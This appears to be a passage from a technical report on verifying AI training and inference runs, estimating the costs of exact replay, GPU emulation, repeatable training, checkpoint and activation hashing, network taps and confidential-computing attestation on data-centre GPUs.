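Exact replay also takes more computing than the tolerance-based checks described earlier, which save time by processing a finished reply in one pass. Processing a finished reply and generating one usually involve different kernels, which round differently. Unless the kernels give identical results in both cases, the verifier has to regenerate the reply token by token, which takes about as much computing as the original generation.

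### Imitating a GPU on an ordinary processor

A verifier may not need the provider's type of chip. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and rounds exactly as a GPU does. To reproduce an A100's matrix unit, for example, it aligns a group of products to the largest one, drops the bits outside a 26-bit window, and adds the rest as integers. GPUs also approximate exponentials in their own way, so the emulator looks these up in a 4-gigabyte table recorded from the chip.

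The emulator matched every bit of Qwen3-4B's feed-forward computation on A100, L40, L40S and H100 chips. It also matched 71 million values from an attention block on an A100, and the complete model on short texts. The main exception came from an undocumented family of Nvidia kernels on the H100. With a 100-token text, 38% of the values in one matrix product differed, but at 250 tokens and above all of them matched. The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or training.

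Cankaya estimates the hardware the emulator would need but gives no measured speed for it. The estimate is for checking a daily sample of 3,200 requests, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model with 100 billion active parameters. A sample of this size would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreported 0.1% of its requests. Based on operation count alone, the check would need three server processors, but Cankaya expects emulation to multiply that by at least ten. Thirty processors would be affordable, but the factor of ten is a guess. By the same method, a sample of 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each would need about 4,600 processors.

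### What repeatable training costs

Training is harder to repeat because the backward pass often uses atomic additions. In attention, the gradient for one token's query is a sum of contributions from many other tokens. The GPU divides these tokens among its processors, which add their contributions to the gradient in whatever order they finish. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention library, has a repeatable mode that fixes the order of the additions. Some processors then have to wait for others. Qiang and colleagues report that this reduces the throughput of the attention backward pass by up to 37.9%.

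Other operations slow down only a little, because a large training batch gives the GPU enough separate entries to compute at once that it rarely has to split one sum among several processors. The run as a whole therefore slows down much less. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the whole-run slowdown for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, using the older FlashAttention-2.

| Text length | Ordinary step | Repeatable step | Slowdown |
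|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Matrix products accounted for about 0.8 percentage points of the slowdown, and communication between chips accounted for almost none. Nearly all the rest came from attention, which is a smaller share of the work in larger models. At 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 16% to the operation count of a 7-billion-parameter model but only 4% to that of Llama 3.1 405B. If the slowdown shrank in proportion, it would be about 3% for the larger model instead of 8.2%, though nobody has published a measurement at that scale.

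Better scheduling can reduce the waiting. In the simplest version of DASH, Qiang and colleagues start each processor on a different block of queries. With four processors and four blocks, the first processor works through blocks 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second through 2, 3, 4 and 1, and so on. No two processors then need to update the same gradient at once, and the order of additions stays fixed. Language models need a variant because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which gives some processors less work than others.

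DASH made the attention backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's repeatable mode. For complete language-model layers, the gain was 2–10%. If the largest speedup applied to the worst slowdown from repeatable mode, throughput would still be about 20% below that of the ordinary attention backward pass.

The measurements by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave out tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix among the chips in a server. The chips must then add their partial results in every layer. The order of addition doesn't affect the result with two chips, because a + b always equals b + a, but large runs typically use eight. Sums of more than 128 megabytes varied from run to run on the fastest connection between chips in a server. The two repeatable settings reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%.

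Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the faster of these settings could add 6–10% to the time for a training step. They think the effect may be small in practice, because chips can compute while data is moving, but they have not measured it in a full run. They propose a special routine that always adds the eight results in the same order, which should be feasible because the number of chips and the size of the messages never change.

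Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and then trains on it, has the overhead of both repeatable inference and repeatable training. LMSYS and the team behind the training framework slime got identical training curves from two separate reinforcement learning runs of Qwen3-8B. If generation takes up half of such a run and repeatability makes it take 34% longer, the whole run takes 17% longer, plus any slowdown in training.

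Some developers would make their training repeatable even without an inspector. *DeepSeek-V4* describes repeatable training as very useful for finding hardware and software faults, and Qiang and colleagues say it is becoming standard practice in industry. If a developer already trains this way, verification would not add to the cost of repeatability.

### Matching different chips with rounding logs

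These settings don't make training on an A100 match training on an H100. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) solves this by having the trainer record how it rounded. The trainer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer. The chips' results differ only in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the difference.

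Rounding fails to make two chips' results match when a value lies almost halfway between two rounded values. Suppose the trainer and the auditor both round to one decimal place, and the trainer's chip computes 2.4501 while the auditor's computes 2.4499. The trainer gets 2.5 and the auditor gets 2.4. If the trainer has logged that it rounded up, the auditor can round up too.

Copying every rounding decision would cause new errors. If the trainer's chip computes 2.5001 and the auditor's computes 2.4999, both values round to 2.5 at one decimal place, the first by rounding down and the second by rounding up. An auditor who copied "down" would round 2.4999 to 2.4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when a value is far enough from its rounded result, and otherwise logs "ignore".

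Srivastava and colleagues used rounding and logging to reproduce training exactly across three types of GPU, for an image network with 23 million parameters and GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as it did without these steps, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The slowdown relative to ordinary training is probably much larger. The GPUs tested run 64-bit arithmetic at most one thirty-second as fast as 32-bit arithmetic, so the small ratios suggest that the baseline already used 64-bit arithmetic, whereas frontier developers train mostly in formats of 16 bits or fewer.

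The logs are also large. GPT-2 needed about 20 megabytes for a step on 512 tokens, even after compression. Scaling this by the number and width of the layers gives roughly 100 terabytes for one of Llama 3.1 405B's 16-million-token batches. Almost all of that would be unnecessary, because the auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step. Coarser rounding reduced the number of corrections to zero in these tests. A trainer whose own run is repeatable could presumably also generate the logs later, for only the steps a verifier chooses.

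A dishonest trainer could use the log to influence the result by choosing the rounding direction in close cases. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these choices leave little room for manipulation. In their tests, switching GPU types changed the final weights by less than a hundredth as much as reordering the training data did. They have not worked out what a determined attacker could achieve by choosing the rounding directions.

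### Repeatable operators and a referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a software library that computes many entries of a matrix product in parallel but always adds the terms within each entry in the same order. The results are identical on all chips that follow the same rules for 32-bit arithmetic. The table shows how much longer models took with RepOps than with Nvidia's standard library.

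| Model and chip | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 | 98% | 126% (adapters only) |

These percentages also understate the slowdown for a large run. RepOps works on one GPU at a time and only in 32-bit arithmetic, where an A100's peak speed is 19.5 trillion operations per second. The A100's matrix units reach 312 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, but software cannot change the order in which they add numbers. Switching from ordinary 16-bit training to RepOps could therefore make training more than ten times slower.

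Verde uses these operators to settle disputes between companies that have run the same job. If two companies report different results, a referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the first interval in which they disagree. The companies repeat that interval, storing checkpoints more often, until the referee has narrowed the disagreement to a single training step. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, they repeat less than 6% of the run.

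The referee then compares hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation within the step. It repeats only the first operation whose hashes differ, to determine which company was wrong. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing and communication needed to repeat the whole step.

The referee does little computing, but the scheme at least doubles the total because a second company must run the whole job. With the 67% slowdown measured for training on an A100, the total is 3.3 times the original. The client doesn't need to know which company is honest, but if all of them collude, they can agree on a false result without a dispute. For a treaty, the second company would also need the data and the starting weights, which a state might refuse to give a rival.

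### The verifier's cluster

Re-executing part of a computation takes about as much computing as that part took originally. Repeating the 299 steps sampled from the Llama 3.1 405B run in the earlier example would cost about $20,000 in chip time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one step of such a run would cost about $14,000, or $4.2 million for all 299. That is about twice the earlier extrapolation from inference proofs.

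The verifier still needs a large cluster, because it has to hold the whole model. A training step needs each weight, its gradient and the optimizer's two running averages. At four bytes each, these take 6.5 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, enough to fill the memory of 81 H100s, and activations need more. A cluster of 128 chips working as efficiently as Meta's would take about 13 minutes to repeat a step and 63 hours to repeat all 299.

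For an exact match, the smaller cluster would also have to reproduce the order in which Meta's 16,384 chips combined their results. It could do the work of different groups of chips one after another, then add the partial gradients in the original order. Network switches and communication software also affect that order, which makes it harder to reproduce. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that sums between servers were repeatable under default settings, but tested only two servers.

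Both sides also have to trust the cluster. The developer must be sure that its weights and data cannot leave, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has altered the machines to approve false records. The need for matching chips makes this harder. If a state trains on chips it designed itself, the inspector may have to rely on those same chips to check the run.

An emulator could avoid this problem by running on processors from another supplier, but emulating whole training steps would probably take too long. One Llama step would take a thousand server processors almost seven hours, and 299 steps would take 83 days, assuming the tenfold allowance that Cankaya uses for inference. Someone would also first have to extend the emulator to the backward pass. Emulation would be more practical for checking small pieces of a step, such as a single layer, or for testing whether the chips in the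 verifier's cluster compute correctly.

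## How much data must be logged, hashed and moved?

To repeat a training step exactly, a verifier needs the training transcript, which records everything that went into the step. Without checkpoints, the transcript for a run like Llama 3.1 405B would fit on three large hard disks. A single full checkpoint adds 5.7 terabytes, and the run had about 1.1 million steps.

### What the transcript holds

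| Item | Size for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| Training data, as 15.6 trillion tokens of 4 bytes | 62 TB |
| Order of the data | A few bytes for a shuffling seed, or 15 GB for an explicit list of 1.9 billion texts |
| Model description, hyperparameters and random seeds | Probably less than a megabyte |
| Copies of the software | Probably tens of gigabytes |
| A 32-byte hash of the weights and optimizer state at every step | 35 MB |
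| Hashes of six arrays of intermediate values per layer at every step | 27 GB |
| One checkpoint with the weights only | 0.81 TB |
| One checkpoint with the optimizer state | 5.7 TB |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose putting the settings in one training specification. It lists the operations in each layer, the number formats and rounding rule, the chosen kernels, how the chips divide the model, and the order in which they add their partial results. The developer publishes only a hash of it, so the design stays secret.

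A developer also has to record changes during the run. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta adjusted the data mix several times, doubled the batch size twice and increased the context length in six stages. It then averaged several late checkpoints to produce the final model. The developer should commit to each change before the steps it affects. Otherwise, it could choose data afterward to fit a false record. Restarting from the last checkpoint after an interruption repeats some steps, so the transcript must show which attempt counted. If training is repeatable, both attempts produce the same hashes.

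The table assumes that the verifier uses the same type of chip as the developer. If the chips differ, the developer may also have to keep rounding logs, which could take up far more space than the rest of the transcript. *OVIG* (2026), which checks fine-tuning through gradient signals, reports that exact replay from recorded decisions needs about 1,150 times as much storage as its own method. Replay needs more because it has to record decisions throughout the model, even when training changes only a small part of it.

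### The size of a checkpoint

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form, at two bytes per weight. The weights are enough to repeat a forward and backward pass, but not the optimizer's update. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) puts a full checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model at 980 gigabytes, or 14 bytes per parameter. That matches a 2-byte copy of each weight, a more precise 4-byte copy and two 4-byte running averages. At the same rate, a full checkpoint of the 405B model would take 5.7 terabytes, seven times as much as the weights alone.

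*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 28-terabyte hard disk cost around €500 in early 2026, or roughly $20 per terabyte. The table uses this price to estimate the cost of storage for 1.1 million steps, excluding servers, electricity and backup copies.

| Checkpoint interval | Weights only | With optimizer state | Disks for the full state | Steps repeated to check a random step, on average |
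|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 890 PB | 6,240 PB | $125 million | 1 |
| Every 100 steps | 8.9 PB | 62 PB | $1.25 million | 50 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 0.9 PB | 6.2 PB | $125,000 | 500 |

Keeping the full state at every step would cost about as much as the training run and take up 26 times the 240 petabytes of storage that Meta built for Llama 3. A step takes about six seconds, and writing the 5.7-terabyte state at that storage's sustained speed of 2 terabytes per second would take almost three, so the storage would be busy about half the time.

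Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps is much less burdensome, because developers already save checkpoints often to recover from hardware failures. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes DeepSeek's training cluster, reports saving one about every five minutes while training continues. Five minutes is about 50 steps of the Llama run. For such a developer, the additional cost is mainly for storing old checkpoints instead of deleting them.

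Other techniques reduce the overhead of frequent checkpoints. *LayerCheck* (2026) compares its method with three others, which write checkpoints while training continues, hold them in memory, or save only what has changed. Any compression must be lossless, because a restored checkpoint must match the original bit for bit.

### Choosing the interval

Storing fewer checkpoints means repeating more steps for each check, but the verifier doesn't have to repeat them all. If the developer has published a hash of the state at every step, the developer can start from the nearest earlier checkpoint, regenerate the state just before the sampled step and send it to the verifier. The verifier compares that state with the published hash and repeats only the sampled step.

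Let N be the number of steps in the run, C the size of a checkpoint, p the price of storage, k the number of steps checked, c the cost of computing one step and I the interval between checkpoints. The total cost is then roughly

NCp/I + kcI/2

The first term is storage, which falls as the interval grows. The second is recomputation, which rises with it. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

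I = √(2NCp/(kc))

For the Llama run, one step costs about $67 in chip time. With 300 checks and disks at $20 per terabyte, the total cost is lowest when a checkpoint is saved about every 110 steps. At 100 steps, storage costs $1.25 million and recomputation $1 million, for a total of about 2% of a $100 million training budget. An interval of 10 or 1,000 steps would raise the total to between $10 million and $13 million.

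The best interval between checkpoints depends on the type of storage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that storing 81 terabytes costs about $50,000 per year, 30 times the price of bare disks. At that rate, the best interval would be about 620 steps, and a year of storage plus recomputation would cost $12 million. Old checkpoints therefore belong on cheap disks rather than on the fast storage that a training cluster uses.

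### Sampling before deletion

A developer can avoid storing most of this data if the verifier picks the steps to check while the run is still going. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a rolling window that holds the weights from the last 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes. At Llama's pace, that window covers only ten minutes of training. A one-day window with the full optimizer state would take about 82 petabytes, a third of Meta's storage.

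The verifier could instead draw random numbers automatically every few minutes, after the developer has published its hashes for the latest steps. The developer would keep the sampled states and delete the others. For 300 checks, the sampled states would take up 1.7 petabytes, or about $34,000 in disks. Nobody would have to recompute anything to reach the sampled steps. Nguyen and colleagues measured a similar saving on very small networks. When the trainer committed to one epoch at a time, it needed 5 to 17 times less storage than when it kept every checkpoint until the end.

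The drawback is that nobody can go back to a deleted step. If a whistleblower later reports that something happened in the fifth week, the verifier needs a checkpoint from around that time. Also keeping one full checkpoint every 1,000 steps would add $125,000 to the cost. Reaching a given step would then take an average of 50 minutes on Meta's cluster and cost about $34,000.

The dispute procedure of Arun and colleagues has the same trade-off. With 100 checkpoints at each stage instead of 20, the two companies repeat less than 1.1% of the run. At Llama's scale, 100 full checkpoints would occupy 570 terabytes, and repeating 1.1% of the run would take about 20 hours on the original cluster.

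### Why only hashes of the activations can be kept

Checkpoints record the weights, but a verifier who wants to check part of a step also needs evidence of its intermediate values. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose hashing six arrays in every layer at every step: the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values used in attention, and the attention output.

For Llama 3.1 405B, these arrays take about 275 megabytes per layer for a text of 2,048 tokens, or 35 gigabytes over the 126 layers, which is 17 megabytes per token. A batch of 16 million tokens produces about 270 terabytes, and the whole run about 270 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Disks to store the whole run's arrays would cost more than $5 billion. The cluster would also have to write about 45 terabytes per second, over 20 times the sustained speed of Meta's storage.

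The hashes take only 24 kilobytes per step. They are enough because a repeatable run lets the developer regenerate any array from a stored state and the training data. If the regenerated array has the published hash, it is the array from the original run.

### What hashing costs

In tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, just reading the arrays from GPU memory slowed training by 0.2%. A test kernel that also processed the arrays added another 1.6–3.3%, because it competed with training for the GPU's processors. The researchers estimate an overhead of 0.5–1.5% for an optimized version. On a $100 million run, computing the hashes would cost $0.5–1.5 million, and the disk space to store them would cost less than a dollar.

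The underlying estimate is based on one text of 2,048 tokens per step, which takes 300 to 450 milliseconds to hash on one chip. A Llama batch is about 7,800 times as large, but 16,384 chips share it, so each chip would have to hash about 17 gigabytes per six-second step. At the assumed speed of 80 to 120 gigabytes per second, that takes 0.14 to 0.21 seconds, or 2–4% of the step if none of the hashing overlaps with training. This is close to the overhead of the test kernel, so the larger batch does not undermine the estimate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still list hashing among the overheads that need testing on a realistic workload.

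Ordinary hashing would be much slower, because a hash function usually processes its input in sequence and leaves most of a GPU idle. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* splits each array into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and then hashes the list of chunk hashes on the CPU. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models, builds a complete Merkle tree on the GPU.

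Arun and colleagues warn that hashing a large model's state after every step can add a great deal of overhead. It should add little in a run like Llama's, because each chip stores only about 350 megabytes of the state and could hash it in three to four milliseconds. The overhead is larger when steps are short, which may explain the slowdown in Liu and Sharma's much smaller runs.

The choice of hash function depends on how the verifier will use it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues choose Poseidon for the arrays because its finite-field arithmetic is easy to verify inside a cryptographic proof. Opening a value inside the proof would take about 100 times as much work with SHA-256, a standard hash function. But network cards and reprogrammable chips compute Poseidon at less than a gigabyte per second, so the design uses SHA-256 for network traffic. A verifier who only reruns steps can use SHA-256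 throughout.

### Sending checkpoints to an inspection site

The time to move a checkpoint depends on the connection.

| Connection | One full checkpoint, 5.7 TB | 300 sampled states, 1.7 PB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 13 hours | 158 days |
| 10 gigabits per second | 76 minutes | 16 days |
| 100 gigabits per second | 8 minutes | 38 hours |

The training data for one step adds only 64 megabytes. Couriers could carry the 300 sampled states on 61 hard disks. A run with a checkpoint every 100 steps produces 62 petabytes, which would take 58 days to move even at 100 gigabits per second. The developer should therefore store the checkpoints and send only the states that the verifier selects.

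A connection that can send out a checkpoint in eight minutes is a security risk, because a thief could use it to steal the model just as quickly. It also conflicts with a verification method suggested by Scher and Thiergart, which limits the external bandwidth of groups of chips so that they can send out text but not the gradients needed to train with other groups. If 128 chips each generated 2,000 tokens per second, they would need only about one megabyte per second to send the text. At that speed, a full checkpoint would take 64 days to send. Placing the verifier's cluster next to the developer's, or moving disks while both sides supervise, would avoid the conflict.

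### Recording traffic between servers

Network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic between servers, could supply evidence that does not come from the developer. Baker and colleagues calculate that each tap would fill a one-terabyte disk every 0.1 to 10 seconds if it stored everything. They conclude that taps would have to keep random samples or process the data as it passes.

In the Llama run, Meta split the model into 128 parts and ran 128 copies in parallel, so each chip handled about 3.2 billion weights. At every step, each chip had to exchange 4-byte gradients and 2-byte weights with the chips handling the same part in other copies. Each chip therefore sent at least 19 gigabytes per step, or 310 terabytes across the cluster. Over the whole run, this traffic comes to roughly 340 exabytes, somewhat more than all the activations. Storing one byte in 10,000 would take 34 petabytes.

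Hashes solve the storage problem here too. Storing one 32-byte Merkle root per gigabyte of traffic would take 11 terabytes for the whole run, and the developer could regenerate the traffic by repeating the step.

The hashing devices have to keep up with the network. Each of Meta's chips has a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, which can carry 50 gigabytes per second. Traffic averages only about 3 gigabytes per second, but it comes in bursts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a current Nvidia network card, the BlueField-3, can compute SHA-256 at about 10 gigabytes per second, so it would need a large buffer. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a reprogrammable chip that costs $4,000 or less could hash 51 gigabytes per second using about 13% of its circuits. Putting one on every connection in Meta's cluster would cost up to $65 million, about as much as a low estimate of the training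 run's cost. But the devices would last for many runs, and each could serve several connections if it had enough ports.

### Logs of inference

Inference produces much less data to log, because the verifier can regenerate the internal values from the text. A token takes up 4 bytes as text, but its six arrays per layer would take up 17 megabytes for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, about four million times as much.

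Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the outgoing traffic of a data center with 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second. They assume that the service sends every token in its own message with about 200 bytes of formatting. Storing a year of these messages would take 1,260 petabytes, and the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. The traffic is 40 gigabytes per second, which one of the $4,000 chips could hash.

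Without the formatting, a year of replies would take 25 petabytes. Prompts 20 times as long as the replies would add 500 petabytes, although a provider could save space by storing repeated parts of a conversation only once.

The hashes would take another 200 petabytes per year if the device hashed every message separately. Hashing 100 messages together reduces this to 2 petabytes, but the verifier then has to regenerate all 100 to check one. A single hash for a whole month would take almost no space, but checking it would require a month of recomputation.

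Hashing tokens in larger groups also protects customers' privacy, because a verifier who sees the hash of a single token could identify it by hashing all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle than cost. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month costs on the order of 0.01% as much as the inference, but the data may include medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't keep any. They suggest storing the data for only a few days, letting large customers keep their own logs, or having the verifier choose a random sample from the hashes so that the provider can delete the rest of the data. As with training steps, the verifier should draw the sample only after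 the provider has committed to its replies.

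## What does hardware attestation cost, and what must be trusted in return?

Attestation needs no replays, stored checkpoints or repeatable arithmetic, because the chip that runs a computation also signs a statement about its own software. On current data-center GPUs, it slows well-tuned inference by roughly 1–9% and makes training on a single eight-GPU server take 11–13% longer. But the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that the machine's owner cannot extract the chip's keys.

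### From a factory key to a signed report

Attestation is part of confidential computing, which chip makers developed for cloud customers who don't want their provider to read or alter their data. An Intel or AMD processor runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment whose memory the processor encrypts. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) intercepted messages between an H100 and its driver and worked out from them how the GPU's part operates.

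Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, code fixed in the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware (the chip's built-in software) before running it. Later pieces go through the same check. The GPU also hashes firmware and combines the hashes with its factory key to derive a second key, which it uses to sign reports. Altered firmware would have different hashes and so produce a different key.

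Next, the GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret and use it to derive separate keys for the channels between them. A firewall blocks the server's owner from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. When Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register positions, as an attacker might, 99.78% returned zero. About a thousand returned other values, and Nvidia has not published what those registers do.

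The verifier can then request a report containing 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate and checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads the expected hashes from another Nvidia service and compares them with the report. If everything matches, a genuine GPU is running approved firmware.

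The GPU's report does not identify the training program, so the verifier needs a second report, in which the processor signs a hash of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. This software would also have to hash the data, the starting weights and the finished weights, and sign the results. The verifier would need to inspect the software's source code, because the hash alone does not show what the program does. A cluster like Meta's would produce 16,384 GPU reports each time it started, which an ordinary computer could check.

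### Where the time goes

Confidential computing encrypts the processor's memory, the connection between processor and GPU, and, from the Blackwell generation on, the NVLink connections between GPUs (Tinfoil, 2026). Calculations inside the GPU use unencrypted data and run at almost full speed. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured matrix multiplication on a B300, a Blackwell chip, at 99.8% of its normal speed.

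Moving data between the processor and the GPU is much slower because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. Instead, the processor encrypts the data and places it in a shared buffer, from which the GPU copies and decrypts it. In Yin and Wang's tests, this cut the transfer speed for a single program from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Transfers that would normally overlap also ran one after another.

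Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) say in *Confidential LLM Inference* that Blackwell encrypts it, while Yin and Wang say that a firewall protects it instead. An inspector would need to know which is right, because unencrypted memory gives the machine's owner another place to attach a probe.

### Inference

Measured losses in inference throughput range from under 1% to about 59%, depending mostly on the software and the workload. Yin and Wang found the largest loss on a B300 serving one request at a time. Chrapek and colleagues tested one H100, as did Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed Blackwell results besides Yin and Wang's.

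| GPUs and software | Model | Load | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Llama 2 7B | Various batch sizes | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B300, default settings | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests at once | 21% | Yin and Wang |
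| One B300, one setting changed | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests at once | 9% | Yin and Wang |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 64 requests at once | 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 32 requests at once | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
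| Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 32 requests at once | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues report larger gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the confidential speed instead of the ordinary speed used in the table. They did not investigate the cause of the slowdown.

On one GPU, the main cause of the slowdown seems to be the many small exchanges with the processor. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the serving engine vLLM sent the GPU about 185 commands for every round of new tokens. Encryption added about 12 microseconds to each command, which lengthened the round from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds with eight requests in the batch. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. The 39% loss has a related cause, which is that in confidential mode the GPU can no longer start on the next token while the processor is still copying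 the last one. Asad and Grunseid nearly eliminated this loss by moving the copying to a separate thread.

Yin and Wang instead attribute the slowdown to six small copies per round, each taking 44 times as long as usual. They rule out sending commands as the cause of their own results. The two teams used different models and software versions, so both may be right. Both teams agree that the computing itself is not the cause.

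The 9% figure for the B300 compares confidential serving with the fastest ordinary serving, as a provider would. Yin and Wang emphasize a loss of about 1%, but that figure compares confidential runs with ordinary runs that also use the changed setting, which slows ordinary serving.

With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds a further slowdown. The MiniMax-M2.7 results were measured with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token replies. When Asad and Grunseid shortened the replies to 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%, because more of the time went to reading the prompt, which requires more traffic between GPUs than writing the reply does.

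Services that keep switching models lose much more, since every switch sends a full set of weights through the slow connection. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that an H100 used this way had 45–70% higher throughput without confidential computing. This loss may also be mostly due to software, since Yin and Wang cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 to 8.4 seconds by rewriting the loader.

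NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance. The best configurations in independent tests reach that, but standard software often falls well short. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work at Phala. Both companies appear to have a commercial interest in confidential computing, though both teams also published their worst results.

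### Training

The best evidence on training comes from Asad and Grunseid's tests on one server with eight B200s. They do not state the batch size.

| Model | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

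Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Training on a single GPU should therefore slow down very little, as long as the weights stay in the GPU's memory, but this is inferred from the speed of matrix multiplication, not measured.

Earlier estimates were much higher. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. Sending gradients in larger batches reduced the GPT-2 figure to three times. But Nvidia had not yet released the necessary driver, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption with their own GPU code. The B200 results are a better guide to current hardware.

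Developers train every frontier model across several servers, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of such training in confidential mode. The slowdown could be much larger than on a single server. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data must pass through the processors and their encrypted buffers at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for this route on Hopper GPUs, compared with 40 without confidential computing.

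In the Llama 3.1 405B run, each chip had to send at least 19 gigabytes per six-second step to chips holding other copies of the model. That takes more than six seconds at 3 gigabytes per second, and about two seconds at 10 gigabytes per second, roughly the rate Asad and Grunseid measured between processor and GPU. If the chips did no computing while sending, the step would take twice as long at the lower rate and a third longer at the higher one. The 11–13% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a whole frontier run.

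A new standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly within the protected environment, but the system Asad and Grunseid tested does not support it yet. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, also enlarges the protected area. According to VentureBeat, its rack-scale system encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A run on 16,384 GPUs would still span 228 of these racks. Independent measurements of Rubin are lacking.

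### Replacing chips and waiting for better ones

The running cost applies only to chips that support confidential computing. Nvidia's A100 does not. Hopper chips do, but they do not encrypt the connections between GPUs, which leaves a gap if the prover owns the server. Chrapek and colleagues price one version of the H100 at about $30,000. At that price, replacing 16,384 chips would cost about $490 million, four to eight times the estimated cost of the Llama run. The new chips would serve for many runs, and developers regularly buy new ones anyway, so an agreement that waited for normal replacement would cost much less than one that required immediate upgrades. Baker and colleagues also suggest external monitoring devices, some of which inspectors could add to existing chips.

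Today's chips may not be good enough for states that distrust each other. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years. Designers would have to agree on a specification, complete the design and prove it correct. Manufacturers would then produce the chips, certifiers would approve them and developers would install them across whole clusters. If work began now, inspectors could start relying on the chips sometime between 2032 and 2036.

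That estimate is a judgment about how long each stage usually takes rather than a detailed schedule, and it comes from researchers who propose a competing method. Nvidia has moved faster with its commercial products, going from a single protected GPU to a protected rack in three generations, but without asking rival governments to approve the design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect open hardware, which would reduce dependence on a few companies, to take even longer because states would have to coordinate on the design.

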